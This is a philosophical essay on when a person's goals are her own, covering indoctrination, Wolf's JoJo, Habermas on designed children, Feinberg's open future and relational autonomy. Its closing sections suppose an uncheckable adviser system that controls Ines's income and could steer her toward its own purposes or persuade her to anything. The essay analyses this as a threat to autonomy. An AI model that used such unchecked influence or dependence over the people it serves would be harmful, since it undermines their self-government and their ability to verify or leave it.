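All upbringing gives children values they didn't choose, so we need a criterion other than choice to distinguish teaching from indoctrination. Philosophers of education have proposed four, based on the content taught, the teaching method, the teacher's intention and the resulting state of mind.

Antony Flew defended a content criterion, on which indoctrinators implant firm belief in doctrines that are false or that nobody knows to be true. This explains why people worry about indoctrination in religion and politics but seldom in arithmetic. However, a school could teach that the Earth is round by humiliating every pupil who asks how anyone found out, and those pupils would be badly off even though their belief was true. The criterion is also hard to apply to goals, because a goal such as spending one's life in a marsh is neither true nor false.

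A method criterion accounts for the case of the humiliated pupils. On this criterion, indoctrinators use drill, threats, isolation or constant repetition where a teacher would give reasons. This is close to the idea of bypassing, but it has trouble with very young children, because nobody can teach a two-year-old not to bite by argument. Parents use praise, a stern voice and a great deal of repetition, and if that were indoctrination, every decent adult would have been indoctrinated. So whether a method is objectionable depends on what the pupil could assess at the time. A sixteen-year-old can assess a slogan, so drilling it in bypasses that ability, but a toddler who is repeatedly told "we don't bite" has no such ability to bypass.

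In *Indoctrination and Education* (1972), Ivan Snook argued that someone indoctrinates if she teaches a proposition intending that the pupil believe it regardless of the evidence. This definition rightly excludes parents who drill manners into a toddler, because they usually hope that she will understand the point later. But it can also exclude sincere zealots. Parents who grew up in a closed sect may never think about evidence and simply tell their daughter what everyone they know believes, yet she may end up as rigid as if they had planned it. The earlier cases of botched manipulation also showed that a manipulator's intention makes little difference to whether the resulting goal is the victim's own.

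Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena (2009) define indoctrination by the closed-minded belief it produces. The daughter of the zealots counts as a victim if their teaching has left her unable to weigh contrary evidence fairly. The teaching must be the cause, since a stubborn pupil can come out of excellent teaching with a closed mind. It is also hard to distinguish a closed mind from a firm one. Weimer's test helps, since a firm believer, unlike a fanatic, can still take in new evidence.

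The four criteria partly address different questions. Intention and method matter most in deciding whether to blame the teacher, while the outcome matters most in deciding whether the pupil's goal is now her own. Applied to goals, the outcome criterion is whether she can seriously consider giving the goal up, even if she never does.

### Indoctrination that leaves reflection intact

Mirja Pérez de Calleja argues in *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019) that all the main accounts of autonomy wrongly count the victims of one subtle but powerful kind of indoctrination as autonomous. These people acquire and endorse their values and goals through reflection, yet they are not governing themselves when they do so. She suggests that, if a person's history matters to her autonomy at all, an account of autonomy must include a condition on her emotional state, her emotional dispositions and her web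 of emotional dependencies.

Mr. Lonely shows why such a condition might be needed. Suppose nobody in the cult lies to him or stops him from reading what he likes. He thinks carefully, finds the group's values convincing and approves of finding them convincing. But by now his whole well-being depends on the group's acceptance, and Copp says he would be psychologically devastated to feel that he didn't belong. He can follow an argument against the cult, but accepting it would put his well-being at risk. A theory that considers only his reasoning would miss this problem.

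Emotional dependence can't by itself disqualify a goal as one's own. Almost every child depends on her parents' love, and that attachment is a large part of how she acquires their values. Feinberg thought it quite proper for parents to pass on their values by example and precept because of their special intimacy with their children. It is also no defect if giving up the family's faith would hurt. The problem seems to arise when affection depends on agreement. A girl who knows that her father will be sad if she leaves the church, but will still love her, can think about leaving. If she knows that he would never speak to her again, that threat may keep her from having any doubts, even though her belief is sincere.

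### JoJo

Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) contains the best-known philosophical case of a bad upbringing. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the cruel dictator of a small country. Jo adores his son, gives him a special education and lets him watch his father govern. Like many boys, JoJo takes his father as his model. When he grows up, he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of man, he answers wholeheartedly that he does.

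The theories so far suggest that JoJo's goals are his own. His higher-order attitudes support his desires, and no one replaced an earlier self. Even emotional dependence may not be the problem, since we can suppose that his father would have loved him if he had turned out differently. Pereboom's Plum, who became selfish through strict training, is a similar case. But Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible for what he does, because anyone with his childhood might have become just as cruel.

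She accepts that people can't create themselves, and says that a responsible person instead needs to be sane in a special sense, able to recognise and appreciate the world as it is, including what is right and wrong. People with that ability can notice and correct their faults, even though they didn't choose the self that does the correcting. JoJo can't, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that there is anything to correct.

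Wolf was writing about responsibility, and she allows that JoJo acts from his own deepest self. Jonathan Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, applies a similar idea to autonomy. He argues that autonomy is above all the capacity to discern and pursue what really matters, and that authenticity is secondary. On this good-reasons view, JoJo lacks autonomy even if he wholeheartedly endorses his cruelty, because he can't see what is worth wanting.

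The obvious worry about the good-reasons view is that a government might decide heretics can't see what is worthwhile, conclude that they don't govern themselves, and take over their lives. Knutzen argues that the view, properly understood, need not conflict with liberal commitments. It helps that the requirement is only to be able to see what is worthwhile. Ines could pick a foolish project and still be autonomous, provided she was able to see what was foolish about it.

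JoJo's cruelty can still be his own. It is probably his most characteristic trait, and people who met him would be right to think it showed who he is. In terms of the division between competency and authenticity, his cruelty is authentically his, but he lacks one of the abilities that self-government requires. The good-reasons view explains what his father deprived him of better than it explains whose values he now has.

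It also has an odd consequence as a test of ownership. Suppose a saint brings up JoJo's twin, who admires her just as uncritically and becomes just as wholeheartedly kind. If seeing what is worthwhile made a value one's own, the twin would own his kindness but JoJo would not own his cruelty, although both boys simply copied the parent they loved.

### Education with the adult in view

Stefaan Cuypers and Ishtiyaque Haji, in *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008), apply these questions to schooling. Teachers who want children to think for themselves must first make them care about reasons and evidence, and a child can't assess whether these are worth caring about until she already cares about them. So even an education in critical thinking seems to begin with something like indoctrination.

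They think we should ask whether giving a small child her first values, in a particular way, will prevent her from being morally responsible later for what she does because of them, not whether those values are authentic in themselves. Parents who teach a boy to be honest by praising him, and by explaining things as he grows older, leave him able to become responsible for acting honestly, while parents who beat him until he is too frightened to lie do not, even though they wanted the same result. Teaching a child to care about evidence easily passes this test, since it helps people to become responsible. Jo the First's lessons fail it if Wolf is right about what they did to his son.

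This seems the most useful proposal for parents, because they can act on it. It tells us less about whether a grown child's goal is her own, since she may be fully responsible for pursuing a goal that still feels like her mother's. Suppose Ines's love of the marsh came from her mother, who took her out to count herons every Sunday from the age of four. If her mother also listened when Ines talked about becoming a teacher, we have no reason to doubt that the marsh is Ines's own goal. Now suppose her mother went silent for days whenever the subject of teaching came up. At fifty, Ines can list the objections to the marsh and agrees with several, but the thought of stopping makes her feel sick. Someone who simply loved the place would hate to stop too, so we would have to find out whether she fears losing the herons or fears her mother's silence.

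## Designed children and the right to an open future

Suppose Ines's mother had never taken her to count herons, and had instead chosen her genes so that she would grow up to love wetlands. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Jürgen Habermas (2003) argued that a child who learned that her parents had designed her might no longer be able to see herself as the sole author of her life, as a child with an ordinary upbringing can. Unlike the goddess who made Ernie, parents can't foresee a child's life. They can only change the odds of some trait, and then they stay to raise the child.

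### What parents can choose in late 2026

Parents cannot yet choose what their child will love, but those who use in vitro fertilisation can select among their embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and the parents decide which embryo to implant. Selection doesn't change an embryo's genes, so the parents can only choose among the combinations of their genes that chance has produced. Tests for a disease like Tay-Sachs look for faults in a single gene, while predictions of height or intelligence add up the tiny effects of many genes and are much less certain.

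The company Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, hair and eye colour and intelligence, as CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, its genetic model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. This projection doesn't show that any child benefits, and organisations have questioned its accuracy and its use in clinics. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't buy.

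Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA, and the child can pass the change on to her own children. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited. A year later the German Ethics Council judged such editing untenable for the time being because of its unforeseeable risks, though it denied that the human germline is inviolable in principle. Companies are now trying to change that assessment. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing a gene-repair technique on cells. The company hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

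None of the traits parents can select is a goal. Parents can pick the embryo with the higher predicted IQ and hope for a mathematician, but they can't pick the wish to do mathematics. In most of Habermas's examples, too, parents choose a talent and hope the child will use it.

### An expectation that the child cannot answer

Habermas opposed what its defenders call liberal eugenics, a policy under which the state stays neutral and parents choose genetic improvements for their children according to their own values. The defenders argue that parents who may hire tutors and send their children to training camps should also be free to choose their children's genes. Habermas thinks that choosing a child's genes is different from arranging a child's education or training.

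1. Parents who choose a trait do so with some intention, and the child later meets this intention as an expectation about what she will do with her life.
2. Parents who pass on an expectation by raising a child do it through talk and example. She can say no. Even if she couldn't at the time, she can go back over her childhood as an adult and free herself from much of it.
3. When parents fix an expectation in the genes, there is nobody yet to talk to, and the child can never undo what they did. Habermas calls the genetic programme "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact".
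4. If she rejects their intention, she still carries it in her own body, so she may be unable to see herself as the "undivided author" of her life.
5. She also can't become her parents' equal in the usual way. Children normally outgrow their dependence, but a designed person can never change places with her designer.

The fourth step rests on an idea Habermas takes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, that every birth brings a new beginning into the world. He thinks other people shape us so thoroughly that we need something in ourselves that they did not make to distinguish who we are from what has happened to us. Our bodies provide this, because until now nobody decided what they would be like. If a person finds her parents' plans in her body too, she has nothing left that is only hers.

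Habermas accepts some genetic interventions. A doctor who repairs a gene for a terrible disease can assume that the future person would agree, because practically everyone wants to avoid extreme suffering. Parents who add a talent cannot assume this and go by their own preferences.

The argument contains two claims. The first, about real freedom, is that design leaves a child fewer lives to choose from. The second, about self-understanding, is that learning of the design makes it hard for her to see whatever life she chooses as her own doing. Habermas makes both claims but relies mostly on the second. He says that the change "would take place in the mind", however little the genes turn out to determine. He also says that the designer violates no existing person's rights, but harms the child's sense of herself as a free and equal member of the moral community.

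In *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, Pugh (2015) finds two arguments for the claim about self-understanding. The first, which Pugh calls the empirical argument, is a prediction that designed children will feel unable to go against their parents' wishes because they embody those wishes. The second, the argument from natality, is that a person can think of herself as the author of her own life only if she can trace herself back to a beginning that no one controlled.

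Neither argument shows that a designed person's goals are not her own. Ernie's case suggested that a goal can be someone's own even if another agent planned it, and a person can be wrong about whether she is the author of her life. But on endorsement theories, her mistaken belief that a goal isn't hers could become true, because a woman who sees her love of mathematics as her father's project will find it hard to endorse it wholeheartedly.

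### Genes, tennis lessons and luck

Critics often reply that genes don't fix aims. Herissone-Kelly (2012), in *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*, points out that an embryo altered for athletic ability may grow into someone who never develops it, and that the alteration might affect her life a good deal without determining all of it. This is a good reply to the claim about real freedom, but it doesn't answer the claim about self-understanding, because a girl who has never touched a racket may still feel that her strong arms were meant for a plan she has failed to carry out.

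Habermas considers the objection that training can be just as irreversible. For example, parents might drill a small girl at tennis before she is old enough to accept or refuse. If she grows up wanting something else, she can't get those years back. Habermas answers that such training is open to the same complaint as choosing a child's genes, so it can't excuse that choice. This is fair, but it weakens his contrast between upbringing, which a child can respond to, and genes, which she can't. Pugh adds that a mother's diet affects her child before birth, and that some parents play music to the foetus to benefit it. Hardly anyone thinks these things prevent the child from being the author of her life.

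The third step has a further difficulty. A designed child has to deal with both her genes and her parents' expectation. She can't change her genes, but neither can anyone else, and the expectation comes from her parents rather than from the genes. It reaches her after birth, through the piano in the hall and the sighs when she leaves it shut, and she can argue with it as any other child can. Habermas says in his postscript that a young person could call her designer to account and demand to know why he chose mathematics over music. If she can do that, she can answer the intention behind her design.

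The objection from luck is that nobody chooses their own genes, so parents who choose them take no choice away from the child. Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement on other grounds, raised this against Habermas. Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy made a related point when Habermas presented his views in New York. They couldn't see why it should matter to someone's moral standing whether her genes came from chance or from a designer. Habermas replied that someone is responsible for a design, whereas nobody is responsible for chance. The child may therefore have a justified complaint against her designer, but it's hard to see how having someone to blame for a talent makes her any less the author of what she does with it.

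Herissone-Kelly shares the common unease about enhancement and tries to defend it, but his defence works best for people who alter their own genes, a case that Habermas mentions only briefly. He imagines having his genes altered so that he could run a mile in four minutes. He thinks it would feel as though someone else had run it, because the ability didn't grow out of the self he had already accepted as his. But a child whose parents altered her as an embryo has had her ability for as long as she has had a self, so it has nothing earlier to clash with. Her designer is responsible for the ability's origin, but people normally take responsibility for having a trait, and she can do that as well as anyone. This agrees with the view that a self forms gradually and that a small child's first values don't displace older ones.

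Some enhancements might widen a child's choices. Allen Buchanan and three colleagues argued that parents may improve "general-purpose means", such as a good memory, which are useful in almost any plan of life. Habermas doubts that parents can know what will help. Someone who can't forget may find her memory a curse, and a very clever child has to cope with others' envy and perhaps with her own restless ambition. Pugh replies that parents are never certain. They read bedtime stories because stories probably help a child learn to read, and nobody calls this an unjustified gamble, even though a story might conceivably leave her with a lasting melancholy. Habermas seems to ask for more foresight than parents need to choose a school.

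Habermas concedes more on reversibility. When the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked him to vary the details of his example, he agreed that his argument would not apply if the grown child could painlessly undo the change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks our more advanced descendants will probably be able to frustrate our designs. Pugh welcomes the point but notes that a child might have to wait many years until she was old enough to consent to a reversal. She might also not dare to tell parents who had spent a great deal of money on her that she wanted one.

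### Whether the harm is only a guess

What remains of Habermas's case depends heavily on how designed people would feel, and several critics ask for evidence. Oliver Feeney holds that such arguments lack a sufficient empirical basis. Nicolae Morar cites psychological studies that don't support the claim that genetic modification would damage a child's social or emotional development. Morar wrote in 2015, three years before He Jiankui announced the birth of the twins, so nobody could have studied edited children directly. Dieter Birnbacher's comparison with test-tube babies is more concrete, since many of them have grown up and are treated as equals. Habermas answered that he was worried about how designed people would regard themselves, not about discrimination. This is a reasonable clarification, but it makes his worry about equality depend on a prediction about feelings too.

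Habermas is less confident of this prediction than his critics suggest. He asks why people shouldn't get used to having a designed genome and say "so what?", as they got used to Copernicus and Darwin. He also allows that a child may adopt her parents' hopes as her own, as happens in families with a traditional trade, and that she would then not feel alienated. He argues that parents can't be sure in advance that she will adopt them, and so should not take the risk.

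*Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* (Wienmeister, 2022) defends Habermas and argues that both sides have misread him. They treat his argument as a forecast of what gene editing will do to children, though the evidence for any such forecast is bound to be weak. Wienmeister reads it as an argument about which ends people should pursue and what sort of beings they want to be. On this reading, the exact influence of genes on character hardly matters. The issue is whether we want parents to have this kind of choice over their children, given how much we value seeing ourselves as free and equal.

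The text supports this reading well. Habermas accepts the same technique when doctors use it for healing, so he can't be objecting to the technique itself. He also says that he has no conclusive moral argument and is offering a view about how the human species should understand itself. Wienmeister also discusses Leon-Philip Schäfer's point that the option of editing embryos affects even children whose parents refuse it. Once parents have that option, any child can ask hers why they didn't use it, and her genes result from a decision even if nobody edited them.

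Wienmeister acknowledges that her reading has drawbacks. Without a claim about what genes do to character, Habermas has less reason to treat editing so differently from education, but to make that claim he needs the evidence his critics ask for. And if a community decided, after proper discussion, that enhancement was part of a good life and that future children would agree, his argument would give it no decisive reason to stop. Wienmeister has probably found the best version of Habermas's argument, but it is advice for people considering whether to design children, and it can't settle whether a designed adult's goals are her own.

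### What an open future rules out

Joel Feinberg's right to an open future concerns what a child will be able to do, so it doesn't require a guess about feelings. Feinberg distinguished rights that adults and children share, such as the right not to be assaulted, from rights that only adults can exercise, such as the free choice of a religion. He thought children also have rights of their own. Some come from their dependence on adults for food, shelter and care. Others, which he called rights-in-trust, are adult freedoms that someone must protect for the child until she can use them.

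Someone who cuts off a baby's legs has already violated her future freedom to walk where she likes, even though she can't walk yet. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) cites this example from Feinberg and explains that the adults in charge act as trustees, who sometimes have to protect a child's future from the child herself. This is a natural justification for sending a boy to school when he would rather not go. Feinberg thinks courts should try to send children into adult life with as many opportunities as possible. Darby (2013), in *The child’s right to an open future*, states that parents should not close off choices that a child could make for herself once she is mature, and asks whether this rules out circumcising healthy boys.

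Taken literally, the rule is impossible to follow. A girl who practises the violin four hours a day from the age of five can't also train seriously as a gymnast, and if she does a little of everything, she will probably become neither a violinist nor a gymnast. Parents who bring up a child in a religion deprive her of a secular childhood, and the reverse is also true. It is also unclear how to count options, for example whether ten possible careers make a future more open than one close community that the child could leave.

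Millum, in *No right to an open future*, concludes that there is no compelling argument for a distinctive right to an open future, whether it is supposed to forbid things or to require them. In his view, whatever is justified in appeals to an open future follows from the child's interests or from rights that nobody disputes. He may well be right about cutting off a child's legs, which is assault whatever it does to the child's future. But Feinberg's idea can survive in a more modest form, in which parents may rule out many options as long as they leave the child a reasonable range of lives and the ability to choose among them. This is close to Weimer's condition that a person must be able to review a value and give it up, but it also covers what parents must preserve before the child has any values to review.

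Feinberg advises parents to respect a child's native tendencies and to keep her future open relative to those. This helps with an ordinary child. If a boy is always humming, his parents can reasonably put music before gymnastics. But the advice gives no guidance to parents who are choosing the tendencies. If they selected the embryo most likely to be musical, they would satisfy it by encouraging the child's music. Lotz (2006), in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, notes that people have invoked the right against cloning, genetic selection and genetic engineering, though how these practices would threaten it is much disputed.

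### A child chosen for a life, and a child chosen for health

Suppose laboratories could do more than they can now. Ines's mother might pick an embryo with an extraordinary ear for bird calls, or one with a strong natural love of wetlands.

If Ines's mother picks the ear, Ines may grow up wanting to teach, and her mother may never stop mentioning the waste. Habermas calls this a dissonant case, and his worry is realistic here. But if her mother picks the love of wetlands, Ines will probably want what her mother hoped, and there will be no dissonance. His argument is therefore weakest when the design shapes what Ines wants. He could reply that a person must always keep the ability to say no. This is a better standard than harmony because it depends on whether Ines could have disagreed with her mother, not on whether she happens to agree.

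By that standard, much depends on what the selected love is like. Some people are born happier outdoors. If Ines's love of wetlands is an inclination of that sort, she can weigh it against a teaching job or outgrow it. The goal she builds on it is then as much her own as anyone's, and her future is about as open as other people's. If the design left her unable to take any other life seriously, she would be like the servant who can't stop wanting to do laundry. Her mother would then have violated even the modest version of Feinberg's right, because Ines could never seriously consider another career, even though every other career would be open to her.

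The right to an open future applies more easily to editing than to selection. A child whose mother edited her as an embryo can complain that she would otherwise have had more choices. But if Ines's mother selected her as an embryo, choosing another would have produced a different daughter, so Ines can't say that her mother narrowed her future. Habermas discussed a similar puzzle about parents who choose a child's sex. He answered that other people can criticise a design even when the designed person is in no position to object. That seems correct, but it is criticism of the parents. Whether Ines's goals are her own doesn't depend on which technique her mother used.

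Now suppose her mother selected only for health, by implanting an embryo that did not carry a fatal disease. Habermas would allow doctors to edit out such a disease, but he is uneasy about selection because it heals nobody. The parents discard the affected embryo, deciding on its behalf that its life would not be worth living. This may be a serious objection to selection, but it doesn't affect whether the daughter they do have is the author of her life.

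Pugh argues that the health case is a problem for the argument from natality. If a person needs a genome that no one controlled, then a girl whose parents removed a disease lacks one just as much as a girl whose parents added a talent. Habermas could reply that removing a disease imposes no values on her, but health is a value too, and people disagree about what it includes. Some deaf parents, for example, don't regard deafness as an affliction. This suggests that a controlled beginning does no harm in itself, and that Habermas should rely on the expectations that come with it. Expectations would separate the two cases, because parents who wanted a daughter without Tay-Sachs have usually not decided what she should do with her life.

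The predicted IQ scores now on sale fall between these cases. Intelligence is useful in most lives, so selecting for it rules out few futures. But *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) describes how start-ups such as Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Parents who have paid to choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten may find it hard to watch their daughter drop mathematics at sixteen. Her genes won't stop her, so her freedom to choose depends greatly on what her parents say.

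## Aims formed in relationships, and dependence on a superior adviser

Nearly every theory of autonomy can explain why parents' reactions matter, because a parent's silence or disappointment can stop a child from thinking freely about her future. Some philosophers go further and hold that the relationship matters in itself, whatever it does to her thinking.

Relational views of autonomy hold that a person's social relations help cause, or partly constitute, her autonomy. Feminist philosophers developed these views because they distrusted the ideal of the self-made man who needs nobody. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of Paul Gauguin, who left his family to look for subjects to paint in Tahiti and Martinique. Admirers saw this as a sign of independence, though Lee suggests that his art depended on support from the family he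 left.

Hardly anyone disputes the causal version, on which relationships help or hinder people in becoming autonomous. Parents, teachers and friends give people the skills and confidence to run their own lives, and a controlling household can stunt both. On this version autonomy is still something in the person's mind, whereas on the constitutive version certain relations are part of what autonomy is, much as having a spouse is part of being married.

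Mele's Ann and Beth had the same values and abilities but different pasts. To see how the two versions differ, suppose instead that two women have the same minds and pasts, but only one now lives under someone else's power. If relations matter only as causes, the two are equally autonomous until that power changes how one of them thinks. A constitutive theorist can say that they already differ in autonomy.

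### Power, self-worth and readiness to answer

Marina Oshana defends the boldest constitutive view, that an autonomous person must have actual power and authority over the choices that matter most to the direction of her life. In her example of the contented slave, a man knowingly and freely chooses bondage. Even if his master never punishes him, he is still subject to the master's whims, so Oshana denies that he is autonomous.

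Another of Oshana's cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes at length, is a woman under the Taliban who may endorse the way she lives. She may not support herself or travel without a male relative, and she has no legal custody of her children. Any show of independence would bring swift punishment. Oshana thinks the woman's approval can't make her autonomous, and that a competent prisoner who has just been released is autonomous even if he would rather go back.

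Oshana is surely right that this woman lacks something important, which a theory based only on endorsement leaves out. But Oshana's theory is about whole lives. It allows that people living in slavery may have local autonomy about particular desires, so it gives us no reason to say that the contented slave's love of music is really his master's.

Paul Benson looks instead at how a person regards herself. He describes an excitable, imaginative woman who is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a doctor she trusts, treats her temperament as a mental disorder, and the medical establishment supports him. She becomes disoriented and loses her sense of her own worth. Her reasoning is intact, and she formed her low opinion of herself by relying on an authority that everyone around her respects. Benson still thinks she has lost autonomy, because she no longer regards herself as competent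 to answer for what she does.

Natalie Stoljar objects that this condition is too easy to meet. Benson himself had described an eighteen-year-old student who does well at everything but feels bad about her looks and spends a lot of time and money on them. She may feel fully competent to answer for her conduct by the standards of the fashion industry, which she accepts.

Andrea Westlund thinks an autonomous person must be disposed to answer for her guiding commitments when real or imagined critics challenge them. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One will listen to criticism and reply to it, even if it never persuades her, and the other won't. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. The second may be able to construct an argument, but she doesn't expect herself to. Westlund calls deference deep when a person hears every challenge as addressed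 "through her to someone else".

Stoljar objects to Westlund's view in *Commentaries on Catriona Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera* (Benson, Christman and colleagues, 2011). She points out that both women treat their faith as essential to who they are, so readiness to answer can't be what makes it their own. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, largely accepts this and concludes that a person can have autonomy without authenticity, or the reverse. Stoljar argues in a later chapter, *Answerability*, that readiness to answer may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, considers it a useful rule of thumb for spotting autonomous action, but not an account of what autonomy is. It does seem a good rule of thumb, and we learn more from it about how someone holds a goal than about whose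 goal it is.

### Doing what someone wants because they want it

Most of these philosophers also discuss Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She is happy and proud to do so. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

Garnett gives a precise definition of the wife's deference in *Ghost-Written Lives*. Person B defers to person A if B treats the fact that A wants something as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. A robber's threat gives his victim the same kind of reason. She has as much reason to hand over her ring as her purse, or to stand on one leg, if that is what he asks. The wife faces no threat, but she treats her husband's wishes as the victim has to treat the robber's. Garnett concludes that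 the wife is under her husband's rule, even if her deference comes from her deepest self.

Love differs from obedience because it responds to a person's interests. An elderly man might want to move in with his daughter, although a good care home would suit him better. If she takes him in simply because he wants it, she is being obedient, whereas if she refuses for his sake, she may be acting out of love.

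### The monk, the soldier and the religious woman

Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman hold content-neutral theories, which put no limit on what an autonomous person may want. Dworkin allowed that a monk living under orders, or even a willing slave, could be autonomous. Stoljar thinks this is too permissive. She discusses women who had free access to contraception but risked pregnancy, partly because they had absorbed the idea that women shouldn't plan for sex. In her view, preferences that depend on such oppressive norms aren't autonomous.

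Garnett raises a difficulty for any such restriction. If the bad norm is part of the woman's real self, then she is governed by that self when she acts on it. If the theorist says her real self doesn't matter, he still has to explain why a mistaken value is a failure of self-government, since countries can govern themselves badly and presumably people can too.

Oshana, Benson and Westlund don't forbid any particular preference, but critics think Oshana's theory, at least, is still insulting to many people. Uma Narayan describes the Pirzadi, a community of Sufi women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they value the modesty and standing it signifies. Serene Khader warns that opposing women's choices in the name of freeing them can imply that oppressed people are poor judges of their own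 interests. Christman thinks Oshana's theory contains a hidden egalitarian ideal that reasonable people could reject.

James Rocha, another commentator on Westlund, proposes that we owe respectful treatment to anyone capable of autonomy, even someone who isn't currently autonomous. On this view, we may argue with a woman whose values seem to work against her, but we may not coerce her. This answers the worry about paternalism, though it probably won't console a woman who has thought hard about her faith and is told she isn't governing herself.

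Garnett's answer is better because it preserves both reactions. Garnett describes a woman who has always dreamt of serving her country and enlists in wartime. At the front she has to obey orders, and the army shoots deserters. Garnett calls her "autonomously nonautonomous" because she has second-order autonomy, having chosen this life, but lacks first-order autonomy within it. The same description fits many monks. It lets us respect the choice while acknowledging that someone else decides how the person spends their days. The soldier's patriotism and the monk's devotion can still be entirely their own.

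Catriona Mackenzie proposes that autonomy has three dimensions. Oshana's theory describes self-determination, which concerns a person's opportunities. The content-neutral theories describe self-governance, which concerns her skills and capacities. Westlund and Benson describe self-authorization, which is regarding oneself as entitled to decide. Recognizing all three seems more sensible than choosing one theory over the others. A willing nun may have a high degree of self-governance and self-authorization but less self-determination, depending on whether she can leave.

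### The same conversation with a more powerful adviser

In marsh variant (a), Ines chooses the marsh after weeks of argument with the adviser. Suppose every word of those conversations stays the same and only the relationship changes. The adviser now knows far more than Ines does about wetlands, money and Ines herself, and she cannot check what it tells her. It runs her accounts and the pumps, could stop doing so tomorrow, and needs nothing from her.

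On Frankfurt's theory nothing has changed, because Ines's attitudes fit together exactly as before. Historical theorists will mostly agree, since she still weighed reasons and no one bypassed her judgment. Someone who thinks relations matter only as causes will also find nothing wrong yet, but might worry about what ten years of this will do to her confidence.

Oshana could object to Ines's dependence on the adviser. If the adviser only supplied reading lists, its power to withdraw them would hardly matter. But if her income and home depend on it, she resembles a serf whose lord controls her daily routine. It makes no difference that the adviser has never threatened her, just as it makes none that the contented slave's master never punishes him.

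The objection applies to her life more than to her goal. Suppose Ines chose the marsh in April and handed over her accounts in June. It is hard to believe that the marsh stopped being her own goal then. But handing over the accounts changed how easily she could give it up, which also matters under Weimer's condition for holding a value autonomously. If the adviser would help her just as readily to become a teacher, she can still reconsider. If she suspects that its help depends on her sticking with the marsh, she may stop letting herself have doubts, like the girl whose father would never speak to her again if she left the church.

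Benson would ask how the adviser affects Ines's opinion of herself. It never calls her unstable, but it is right about the reeds, then the grant application, then her quarrel with her sister. Carolyn McLeod holds that autonomy requires justified self-trust, so Ines loses no autonomy if she stops trusting her guesses about water levels, which were bad. The danger is that she will stop trusting her judgement about everything else too. The adviser may be able to predict which life she would enjoy most, but someone still has to decide how much enjoyment should count, and after being wrong so often, Ines may no longer think she is fit to decide that.

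### Doctors, spiritual directors and friends

Superior knowledge can't be the whole problem, because doctors have it and we don't think patients are ruled by their doctors when they take prescribed pills. Garnett explains why with an example in which his doctor recommends medicine X, but while she is away from her desk, he reads on her screen that she has a vendetta against him and that medicine Y would be best. If he wants to defer to her expertise, he should take Y, because patients rely on a doctor's judgment about their health, not on what the doctor wants.

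Ines can't read what is on the adviser's screen. If it recommended restoring the marsh for purposes of its own, she would be following its will while believing she was following its judgment. A patient can ask for a second opinion, and a medical board can investigate a doctor. Ines has no such checks, so even if the adviser is perfectly honest and she is in the position of a patient, she can only hope that she is.

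Lack of reciprocity seems less important than it first appears. Garnett considers a wife who puts her husband's interests far above her own and gets nothing similar in return. He thinks the marriage is unjust, but doesn't think she lacks autonomy. If she did, a devoted parent of a baby would lack it too. Doctors don't need their patients' care either. But when someone needs us, we have some influence over them. A wise friend who recommends the marsh will still want Ines's company if she says no, and will sometimes need her advice, so the friend has reason to put up with her refusals, whereas the adviser's good behaviour doesn't depend on her at all.

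A spiritual director, who guides another person's religious life, is closer to the adviser in some ways, because the director advises the person on what to care about and the person can seldom check the advice. Many people find such guidance helpful and don't seem any less self-governing for it, presumably because they chose the director and can find another. This looks much worse if the director also controls their housing and no other house would take them in.

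The combination of one party's power and the other's inability to leave therefore seems to matter most. Superior knowledge becomes dangerous when nobody can check it, and a one-sided relationship becomes dangerous when the stronger party also has power. To be able to leave, Ines would need not only permission but also someone else who could run the pumps and an adviser that wasn't another copy of the same system.

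### Arguments that Ines can't answer

Suppose Ines says that she would rather teach, and the adviser gives her eleven reasons against it, none of which she can fault. She can still say "I can't answer that, and I still don't want to". That reply makes sense, and it is often reasonable. Losing to a much better debater is weak evidence that the debater is right, because a good enough debater could have won from the other side. But Ines can refuse in this way only if she thinks her own reluctance counts for something. If she has come to see herself as the doctor's wife in Benson's example does, she may find it impossible to refuse, even though nobody has forbidden it.

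A refusal does not prove self-government, though. Killmister describes two young women, Julie and Meredith, whose older partners each say they would find them more attractive with larger breasts. Julie leaves her partner, and Meredith has surgery. Killmister expects most people to doubt only Meredith's self-government. But Julie might have left because her mother told her to, so we would need to know how each woman reached her decision. If Ines accepts the marsh after weeks of thought, her acceptance is not evidence that she failed to govern herself.

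A better test is whether Ines's own values limited what the adviser could persuade her to do. If it could have persuaded her to take up the teaching course or the marsh, but never to cheat the farmers downstream, then her values set the limits. The adviser affected which of several suitable lives she chose, as a friend's chance remark might. If it could have persuaded her to do anything, her choice depends on what the adviser wanted, much as the Deferential Wife's choices depend on her husband's wishes. Garnett's definition doesn't cover this case, because Ines never treats the adviser's wishes as reasons and its arguments sincerely convince her. But her old values no longer limit what she ends up wanting, and in that respect (a) resembles the implant in (d).

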